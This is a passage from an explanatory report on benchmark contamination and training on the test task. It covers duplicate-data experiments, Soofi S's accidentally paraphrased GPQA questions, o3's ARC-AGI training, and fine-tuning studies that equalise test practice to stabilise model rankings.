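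$$0.40\times 0.001 = 0.0004,$$

or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo's data. In one condition, all the examples were clean. In another, they replaced 500 examples with rewritten versions of half of the MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. In the last, they replaced 500 examples with four exact copies of each of those same mysteries. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half of the mysteries after ten passes through the data.

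| Model | Before training | Clean data | With duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The duplicates added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data. For the Qwen models, exact copies had about the same effect. For Olmo, exact copies seemed to add nothing on the unseen half, but the difference between copies and duplicates could be due to chance.

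The Olmo result is the least convincing of the three. After five passes, the clean and contaminated models did equally well on the unseen mysteries. The clean model then fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the final gap of 11.4 points. The Qwen results don't have this weakness, since both clean models improved on their starting scores. All the significance tests compare answers to the same 125 questions, so they account for chance in the choice of questions but not in a particular training run.

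Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gets half of the mysteries right, and all three models started close to that level. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions or set out its reasoning, so it may have had more to learn from a few hundred worked mysteries than a model with that training. Olmo 3 Instruct, by comparison, started at 66 per cent.

The share of duplicates used in the experiment is also open to question. MuSR has no natural duplicates in Olmo's data, so its natural rate there is close to zero, and the rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from MBPP, a benchmark of very common exercises. Even for MBPP, that rate looks high. The version that the researchers searched has 257 test exercises, and if each had duplicates at this rate, they would make up about a tenth of all training examples. That is believable for a collection of coding lessons but not for web text in general,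 unless many examples are duplicates of several exercises at once. The models also saw every duplicate ten times. The experiment shows that duplicates making up 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data can raise a score by 10 points, but it is still unknown how much the duplicates in Olmo 3's actual training data raised its MBPP score.

### Gains on questions with no duplicate

The training data contained no variants of the mysteries in the unseen half of MuSR, but they did contain new versions of other mysteries from the same generator. Training on those is same-distribution training. A developer who trains on variants of some test questions therefore gives the model practice at the whole type of problem, much like training it on earlier problems from the same contest.

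The natural-rate experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gain comes from this practice. The duplicates raised accuracy on the seen mysteries by 16.9 points for Olmo, 13.2 for Qwen3 and 15.3 for Qwen3.5. The gains on the unseen mysteries were two-thirds to three-quarters as large, so knowing a version of the particular mystery accounts for only a quarter to a third of the gain on the seen ones.

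This is a problem for the estimated performance gain, which is the overall score minus the score on unmatched items. In the split-half experiment, the model trained on retold MuSR mysteries scored 86.0 per cent overall and 86.2 per cent on the unseen half. The estimated performance gain is therefore −0.2 points, although training added 20 points. The method assumes that training on some test items leaves performance on the others unchanged, but here training also raised the score on the unseen half.

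A model that does as well on unseen mysteries as on seen ones would probably do about as well on a new batch from the same generator, so the new-problem claim still holds. The same may be true of MBPP. Every exercise has a duplicate in Olmo's data, but a new set of exercises at that level would probably have duplicates there too. The ability claim is in doubt, because the score no longer shows how the model would handle problems unlike any in its training data. Some developers would reply that their aim is to cover every common kind of problem.

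### Soofi S and the rephrased GPQA questions

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English with 31.6 billion parameters. Shortly afterwards, people examining its published training data found rephrased questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, in both English and machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset on which developers usually report scores. The consortium's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the finding and explained how the questions got into the data.

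The consortium had built a dataset called QA-base by paraphrasing the training portions of 25 benchmarks, which its program identified by their labels. GPQA has no training portion, but its makers published the whole test on the website Hugging Face, where it carries the default label "train", so the program paraphrased the test. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, whose tests were labelled "train" or "validation". The consortium had not used any of these three to evaluate the model.

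QA-base made up about 0.05 per cent of the data for the second phase of pretraining, and the developers noticed nothing unusual while the model trained. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually over that phase, from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent, a gain of 22 correct answers. It also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that paraphrased test questions, diluted in other training data, can inflate a score so slowly that the rise looks like ordinary progress.

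They do not estimate how much of the rise was inflation, but Soofi S can be compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium originally reported that Soofi S was 9.6 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. On similar tests the two models are almost level. Soofi S is 1.1 points ahead on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, 1.2 ahead on ARC-Challenge, and 0.2 behind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most of the GPQA lead therefore looks suspicious. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the lead has a standard error of about 5 points. Soofi S is also 15 points ahead on a set of competition mathematics problems, so it may have had a real advantage on the more mathematical science questions.

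The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models without them, which did not change the rankings. It also withdrew a set of "held-out" results because the set included GPQA. The corrected QA-base leaves out all four benchmarks. However, the consortium did not announce a retrained model, so anyone who tests Soofi S on GPQA will still get a contaminated score.

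To prevent a repeat, the developers now check every benchmark against a list of the portions its makers intended for training, which addresses the cause directly. They also search the final training data for word overlap with their tests, but this search would probably have missed most of the rephrased GPQA questions and would have been even less likely to catch the German ones.

Members of the consortium told The Decoder that the episode showed the value of openness, since nobody could have found the problem in private data. They also pointed to a check in which Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on test data it kept private. This gives some reassurance about the other scores, although Ellamind helped build the model.

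Apart from the wrong label, the consortium followed common practice. Olmo 3's developers also train on paraphrased benchmark training data, and Nvidia uses benchmark questions as seeds for synthetic data. For the benchmarks with correct labels, the program worked as intended and gave Soofi S reworded practice questions from the same source as the test.

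## Whether training on earlier problems of the same kind is fair

Training a model on practice questions like the ones in Soofi S's training data usually raises its score, even when none of the questions comes from the test. People disagree about whether the higher score is fair.

### Practising the problems and practising the format

Let $P$ stand for the process that produces a contest's problems, including the committee's favourite topics and usual level of difficulty. Strictly speaking, same-distribution training means that the training data contains problems drawn from $P$, while the test consists of other problems drawn independently from $P$. The finished model $f$ then depends on the practice problems but not on the test items, so

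$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}(f)\,\big|\,f\big]=R_P(f),$$

where $\hat{R}(f)$ is again the measured error and $R_P(f)$ is the expected error on $P$. Chance can push the score up or down, but practice does not bias it. Even if the model had studied a thousand past papers, its result on the next one would be a fair estimate of its results on later ones.

The term also covers real cases, which fit this description less closely. Committees change, and the training portion of a benchmark is sometimes easier than the test portion.

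Learning a test's format matters less. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a model could learn this from one line of instructions or from invented sums with answers in that range. A model trained on past papers learns the format and also which techniques tend to come up. A developer could separate the two effects by training one copy of a model on past papers and another on the same number of unrelated problems in AIME format. Any difference between their scores would come from the contest material.

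Format practice is the easier of the two to defend. If a model solves the stamp problem but writes "thirty-one cents" where the grader accepts only "31", its score is too low, and a little practice corrects it.

### The case for practice

The classical theory of machine learning assumes same-distribution training. One of its simplest results concerns a learner that picks one model from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ after seeing $m$ examples drawn from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the set has an error on those examples within

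$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its expected error on $P$. For a million candidate models, the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points. Language models have far too many possible settings for the formula to give a useful margin, but the condition attached to it still matters. It covers only errors on $P$, the source of the training examples. By this standard, a developer who trains on earlier problems of the same kind is following the rules, and a tester who brings in an unfamiliar kind of problem has changed them.

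The everyday argument that training on earlier problems is fair compares the model to a student practising on past papers. Exam boards publish old papers for this purpose, and a student who works through them learns to solve contest problems, which is the skill the contest rewards.

Users also benefit when training covers the tasks they bring. Suppose a model handles 90 per cent of requests of a familiar kind and 40 per cent of the rest. If 80 per cent of requests are familiar, it succeeds on 80 per cent overall. If the developer adds training examples until 95 per cent are familiar, it succeeds on

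$$0.95\times 0.90+0.05\times 0.40=87.5\%,$$

although it has become no better at unfamiliar requests. Few users would object. On this view, bringing every common task into the training data is a legitimate goal, and a developer should no more apologise for it than a medical school should for teaching the common diseases.

Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, divide a fine-tuning budget among 309 tasks. They favour tasks that have much in common with others and avoid allocating twice to near-duplicates. They compute the mixture without using any benchmark, so they are not choosing tasks to raise a particular score. Yet broad coverage tends to bring in benchmark material. They note that COPA, the common-sense test, appears in both FLAN's training collection and the SuperGLUE benchmark.

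Even people who build tests to resist practice accept part of the argument. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers of one such test, says that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if the pretraining data covers enough of the relevant knowledge and there is a way to check the answers.

### The case against

The objection concerns the ability claim, since many people cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems. If $Q$ is the wider range of problems they have in mind, the score supports that claim only if $R_P(f)$ predicts $R_Q(f)$ well.

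Practice can weaken the link between a model's contest score and its wider mathematical ability, even when the score accurately reflects its contest performance. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a contest's problems and 55 per cent of a wider range of mathematics problems. After heavy practice on past papers, it solves 80 and 58 per cent. It has improved on both, but anyone who reads the contest score as a measure of mathematical reasoning now overestimates it by 22 percentage points, up from 5.

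The comparison with students practising on past papers holds for some exams but not others. Someone who prepares for a driving test by driving acquires the skill that the licence certifies. An intelligence test is meant to measure how well people handle unfamiliar puzzles, so practice on similar puzzles can raise the score without raising that ability. This is one reason psychologists keep their test items confidential. The amount of practice also differs, since a student may get through a few dozen past papers, while a developer can train a model on every paper ever published and generate thousands more in the same style.

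The argument from coverage also has a weakness. A benchmark is a tiny sample of what people ask for, so a developer who chooses practice material to match it will make the model familiar with the benchmark much faster than with users' requests. The unfamiliar 5 per cent may also include the cases people care about most, such as a new disease or an open research problem. Covering common tasks is a sensible way to build a product, but a high score obtained that way is mainly evidence of good coverage.

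### OpenAI's o3 and 300 public puzzles

The two positions conflict over the ARC-AGI tests, which are meant to measure how well a system handles novelty but come with public training puzzles. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed area, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that young children have, such as objects and small numbers. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent.

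ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and some hidden sets. One hidden set is "semi-private" because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, does not publish the puzzles but does send them through AI companies' servers when it tests their models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, later known as o3-preview, solved 75.7 per cent of 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had solved 5 per cent. Chollet called o3 a system that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. According to a note in the announcement, OpenAI had trained the model on 300 puzzles, 75 per cent of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

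ARC Prize's chart labelled o3 "tuned", and some readers took this to mean that OpenAI had made a special version for the test. Chollet explained that the model had adapted to ARC through the public training set, which is meant for this, and that as far as he could tell OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC puzzles. An OpenAI employee added that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further ARC-specific fine-tuning on the final model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said at the launch that the company did no specific work for the benchmark. Part of his remark is hard to make out, and in one transcript he also says that OpenAI targets the benchmark.

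These statements are compatible and describe a general model whose training happened to include 300 ARC puzzles. But a tiny fraction of the data can have a large effect, for example if the model attempted each puzzle many times during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not tell ARC Prize how it had used the puzzles.

Soon afterwards a critic wrote online that o3 had cheated. Within hours the critic withdrew the accusation, put "cheated" in quotation marks and explained that the rules allow training on the public set. The critic still argued that other language models' scores meant something different because those models had not been trained for the test in this way, and that OpenAI would probably have published an untrained version's result if it had been as good. Others replied that earlier winners had trained only on ARC puzzles, and that almost every advance in machine learning involves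 some change of data, so nearly every result would need the same caveat as o3's.

The critic was right to drop the charge of cheating, and the scores show little sign of leaked answers. The public evaluation puzzles had been online for five years, so a model that had memorised them should have done far better on them than on the hidden puzzles in the semi-private set. The tested model scored 82.8 per cent on the public puzzles, 7 points more than on the semi-private set, and the standard error of that difference is almost 5 points.

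The objection about comparisons is stronger. In the same announcement, ARC Prize says that a large ensemble of low-compute entries from its public competition could score 81 per cent on another hidden set, though nobody considered those programs generally intelligent. If specialised systems can score that high, a high score from a model trained on ARC problems could reflect either general ability or specialised training, an ambiguity that would not arise for a model without that training.

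A partial test came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a different version of o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41 per cent on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. According to OpenAI, this version had not trained directly on ARC-AGI, although it had probably met some of the public puzzles on the web. (The later post describes o3-preview's training data as 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 "dataset", which is looser than the original wording and could be misread as including evaluation puzzles.)

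It is still unknown how much of the 23-point gap between 75.7 and 53 came from training on the 300 puzzles, because the released o3 differed from o3-preview in other ways. OpenAI had adapted it for chat and images, and it had less computing available at test time. Computing alone had made a difference of 12 points for o3-preview. The released model also failed to return an answer to seven of the 100 puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize marked those wrong. The ARC training probably doesn't explain the whole advance, though, because the released o3 had no direct ARC training and still solved about ten times as many puzzles as GPT-4o.

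### Overfitting without a leak

In the *ARC Prize 2025* report, Chollet and colleagues argue that models can now "overfit" ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 even though nobody has leaked the private puzzles. Reasoning models can solve problems that differ somewhat from anything in their training data. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model trained on a lot of public ARC material has already seen problems close to the private ones. The report gives public and private sets drawn independently from the same distribution as an example of sets that are too similar.

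This is an unusual meaning of overfitting. In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same distribution, which a private test set would reveal. Here the model does well on the new examples too, and the estimate of $R_P(f)$ is statistically sound. The complaint is that those examples are now familiar, so the score no longer measures what ARC-AGI was built to measure.

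The report's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, while human solvers see each digit on the screen as a colour assigned by convention. ARC Prize's prompt doesn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model must have been trained on ARC material and recognised the format.

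That is convincing evidence of familiarity, but the model could have learned the colour code from program files or discussions as well as from puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help anyone find a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the familiarity adds to scores, or tell whether developers caused it deliberately.

Small, specialised models show more clearly what practice on ARC puzzles can achieve by itself. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from the training puzzles and the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles, without seeing the test answers or any web text. It solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, about the same share as the released o3 solved of the semi-private ones at low effort. Vakde writes that every concept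 needed in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. If so, the evaluation puzzles have new rules made from familiar parts. The same approach solved only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, which combines rules in more complicated ways.

Not all of the 44 per cent comes from practice on other puzzles. CompressARC, a prize-winning method in the 2025 competition, trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples, and still solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The 24-point gap suggests that practice helps a good deal, but it does not measure the effect of practice because the two methods differ in many other ways.

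Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose as they had on its predecessor. The released o3 scored under 3 per cent in April 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition, which made heavy use of synthetic puzzles, scored 24 per cent on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later reached 91.25 per cent. Another system in the 2026 competition, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. That is close to the 37.6 per cent that ARC Prize (2025) had recorded a year earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model it had verified. A small specialist model and a large general one can evidently reach similar scores by very different methods, and we cannot tell from the scores which method a system used.

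### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

Chollet and colleagues responded with a different kind of test. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 handmade games, each with several levels. The player gets no instructions, so it has to try actions to see what they do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

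At first, practice on other games seemed to do models more harm than good. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, covers 160 attempts by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which repeatedly mistook the new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then made the same mistake in the second level and got stuck.

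Scores rose quickly after that. The table gives percentages on the semi-private games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43 | – |
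| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 | – |

Training data can't explain the difference between the last two columns, because both show results for the same model. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had noticed the same effect with an earlier model in July (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026). Some of the early failures on unfamiliar games therefore happened because models couldn't keep their reasoning between moves.

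The rise within the standard column is harder to interpret. ARC Prize maintains that nobody can memorise the games because it keeps a set of them hidden. Hiding games helps prevent exact overlap, but it does not prevent training on earlier games of the same kind. Once the first games were public, any developer could train a model on them, or build hundreds of imitations that also withhold the instructions and the goal. A model trained this way would still have to discover each new game's rules, but it would have had practice at making similar discoveries.

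Whether a model has trained on earlier problems of the same kind matters most when it is compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The human testers had no special training. The result is strong evidence of fast learning if Astra hadn't practised on similar games, but if it had, the comparison is between an experienced player and beginners. The article also describes how Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state. This is a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar game, but practice could also teach it.

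ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. A test of novelty seems to have a limited life, since publishing examples makes the whole category less novel. Open research problems avoid this difficulty, because no answer exists for a model to study. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Practice on earlier mathematics would not make that result unfair, because all mathematicians have had the same practice and none had proved the hypothesis since it was posed in 1859.

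### What developers count as clean

Most developers treat training on earlier problems of the same kind as fair. When they check for contamination, they look for the test items and sometimes for rewritten versions of them, but they count independently written related problems as clean. K2-Horizon's team ignored matches with GSM8K's training questions, and Nvidia counted other problems from the same fields as harmless when it tested its judge. Xin accepts even problems that use the same template with new numbers.

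These rules sort a text mainly by where it came from or how closely it matches a test item. Under them, an independently written egg problem is ordinary teaching material. Spiesberger and colleagues sort by effect, so they could call the same problem a semantic duplicate of the stamp question. Sorting by origin is easier to apply, and it lets developers keep ordinary teaching material in the training data. Removing everything that teaches a model to solve contest problems would mean removing a good part of mathematics.

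The disadvantage of not counting practice on similar problems as contamination is that a finding of no contamination doesn't show whether such practice raised the scores. When Yang and colleagues removed overlapping items from IronLLM's benchmarks, most scores changed by less than 2.5 points. They reasonably conclude that contamination had little effect. But they also describe repeatedly testing the model, looking for weak areas and adding data aimed at them, including synthetic problems, with mathematics and programming among the subjects. If the added data raises accuracy on every item in a benchmark from 60 to 70 per cent, the model scores 70 per cent on both the full and cleaned versions, so comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the gain.

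Yang and colleagues tell readers about the loop. They also explain that adding more instruction-style data to pretraining would have raised their base model's scores, and that they chose not to add more so that the scores would reflect pretraining and not later training done early. This information is useful to readers, even though the paper doesn't estimate how many points the practice added.

### Fair for which claim?

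OpenAI followed ARC's rules, and o3-preview's score supports the claim that a model trained on 300 public puzzles could solve about three-quarters of new ones. The score is weaker evidence that the model could adapt to unfamiliar kinds of task, because it had already trained on this kind. The comparison with GPT-4o's 5 per cent needed the caveat that o3-preview had trained for the test and GPT-4o, as far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell, had not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have shown that differences in such training can change how models rank.

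The same training can therefore be fair for one purpose and misleading for another. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters should be glad if the developer trained the model on thousands of them, and should test it on new letters from the same wards. Someone who wants to know whether the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of document learns little from that test, even if the developer ran it honestly.

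To tell which claim a score supports, readers need to know whether and how the model was trained on similar problems. A useful disclosure would state whether the developer trained on the benchmark's public portion or on synthetic imitations of it, roughly how much, and whether anyone used the benchmark score to choose the data. A result from a version without this training would be even more useful, though for a large model it can require a second expensive training run. ARC Prize's note about o3-preview disclosed in two sentences what kind of benchmark data the developer had trained on. It also stated that there was no comparison with a version without that training, so readers could discount the score without accusing anyone of cheating.

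## How training on the test task distorts comparisons between models

To compare the scores of a model that practised for a test and one that did not, readers need to know how many points the practice added, which developers rarely measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a way to estimate this without seeing the training data. Their estimate covers all training on the test task, which includes much more than practice on past exams.

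In an earlier study, *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) examined claims that models could do tasks "zero-shot", meaning without having seen any examples of them. They called a model contaminated if its pretraining data included training examples of the task, even if it had never seen the test items. They tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets and counted how often a model did better than always giving the most common answer. Models did so significantly more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones.

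Li and Flanigan found no evidence that the later datasets were harder when they looked at the scores of models fine-tuned for each task. Their direct evidence is less consistent. Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, had trained on 33 examples of a task called RTE and scored 10.6 points higher on it than LLaMA. But Alpaca, also built on LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a dataset that had no examples in Alpaca's fine-tuning data.

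### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report including instruction data in pretraining, as with Qwen, or choosing data mixtures by running benchmarks, as with Gemma and Llama 3. Moving the cutoff two months earlier or later did not change the findings.

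A fair comparison has to allow for the computing power that went into each model. The researchers estimated this as six operations per parameter per training token. By that measure, Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about as much as Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion. They then fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r.$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25 per cent on MMLU's four-option questions and practically zero on GSM8K. The threshold $c_e$ is the value of $\log C$ at which models start to do better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of $\log C$. The variable $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

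Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is 10 points, the logarithm is to base 10 and $c_e$ is 22. An older model trained with $10^{23}$ operations would score 25 + 10 = 35 per cent on MMLU. If $\theta$ were 7 points, a newer model with the same compute would score 42 per cent.

The researchers estimated $\theta$ at about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Many older models improved a lot, some from the level of guessing, while newer ones gained little. The newer models' lead shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 36 chat and instruction-tuned models, the lead was smaller to begin with and again disappeared after fine-tuning.

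The result is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a related regression, newer models' remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2), so they could still have a real advantage of up to about 6 points on GSM8K.

The two results also support different conclusions about what the newer models had learned. Multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks can't have taught the older models much of the law, medicine and history that MMLU covers, so those models probably learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model some mathematics. On GSM8K, it could have closed a real gap in ability as well as a gap in test practice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

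### Practice or memorised answers

Leaked test items could also have given the newer models their lead, but two checks by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make this less likely to be the main reason.

The first check used only older models. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice material and compared the copies with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. When the researchers then gave the copies and the originals the same fine-tuning, the lead disappeared. Practice can therefore produce an advantage as large as the one newer models had, and equal fine-tuning can remove an advantage that is known to come from practice.

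The fine-tuned older models also closely resembled newer ones. A program given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could tell older models from newer ones 73.9 per cent of the time. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy was only 52.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The second check changed the form of the questions. MMLU lists four possible answers, labelled A to D, and the model picks a letter. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, usually use *cloze* evaluation, in which the model sees only the question and the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. In this form, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's style, a large lead appeared, roughly as big as the one on MMLU. When they gave MMLU in cloze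 form, the newer models' lead on it disappeared.

The newer models' advantage depended on the lettered options, which suggests that it came from training on multiple-choice questions. Memorised answers should have helped them in both forms, because the correct answer to each question was the same. Memorising that the answer to a particular question was C would help only when the options had letters, but this is unlikely to have produced similar leads on three different benchmarks.

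The fine-tuning results are further evidence against leaked answers, including on GSM8K. Older models caught up by training on other questions. If the newer models had led because they remembered test answers, training on different questions should have left much of their lead in place, unless it also made the newer models forget those answers.

Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR for a public leaderboard partly because it thought that current models were not contaminated with them. GPQA's makers restrict access to the questions, and MuSR was new. Newer models still had a significant lead on both benchmarks, but it disappeared after fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions. Hiding or replacing test questions therefore does not prevent this kind of distortion.

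Fine-tuning didn't remove the newer models' lead on every test. It reduced the lead by only 19 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 33 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, and both remaining leads were significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material did not match these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This partly supports their explanation, but the lead did not disappear, and newer models may also be better in ways unrelated to practice.

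### Changes in rank and in apparent progress

Giving all 56 models the same fine-tuning changed their ranking considerably. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. On MMLU, they moved 4.8 places on average and 16 at most.

The fine-tuning also changed how whole families of models compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. The families had received very different amounts of training on the test task. Qwen's developers deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining text, while Pythia was trained on curated texts that probably contained little of it. After fine-tuning, accuracy depended mainly on compute, and the relationship was much the same for all three families.

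Fine-tuning also made progress over time look smaller. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, once for the models trained before November 2023 and once for all the models. The area between the lines, which represents the improvement since then, shrank to a sixth of its size after fine-tuning. This comparison measures only improvement per unit of pretraining compute. A developer who matches the performance of Llama 2 70B with an 8-billion-parameter model has still achieved something useful, because the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

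Practice also changes comparisons between small and large models. Researchers call an ability *emergent* when small models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. On MMLU, older models began to beat guessing at about $10^{22}$ training operations, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat guessing at about $6\times10^{20}$, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. The smaller models had apparently known some of the answers but had not learned to choose among lettered options.

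### Train-before-test

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Repeating the ImageNet test lowered the models' scores but hardly changed their order, which was typical of the 2010s. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web data designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. They trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

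Rankings of language models are much less stable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether unequal training on the test task was part of the reason. They used 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They ranked the released models on each benchmark, then fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training portion, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked them again.

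To compare two rankings they used *Kendall's tau*. Take every possible pair of models, and let $P$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Its average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two typical benchmarks disagreed about which model was better in roughly 440 of those pairs before fine-tuning and 220 afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

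| Rankings compared | Tau, models as released | Tau, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks and prediction of new ordinary text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The mathematics result is striking because GSM8K and MathQA are supposed to measure nearly the same thing. Someone choosing a model for mathematics by its published scores would often have picked a different model depending on which test they used.

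For the last row of the table, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among base models, this measure predicted the rankings after fine-tuning well (average tau of 0.78), even when taken before any fine-tuning. The new rankings therefore seem to reflect something the models already had, which Zhang and colleagues call *potential*. A single number per model accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70 per cent before, and that number rises with pretraining compute.

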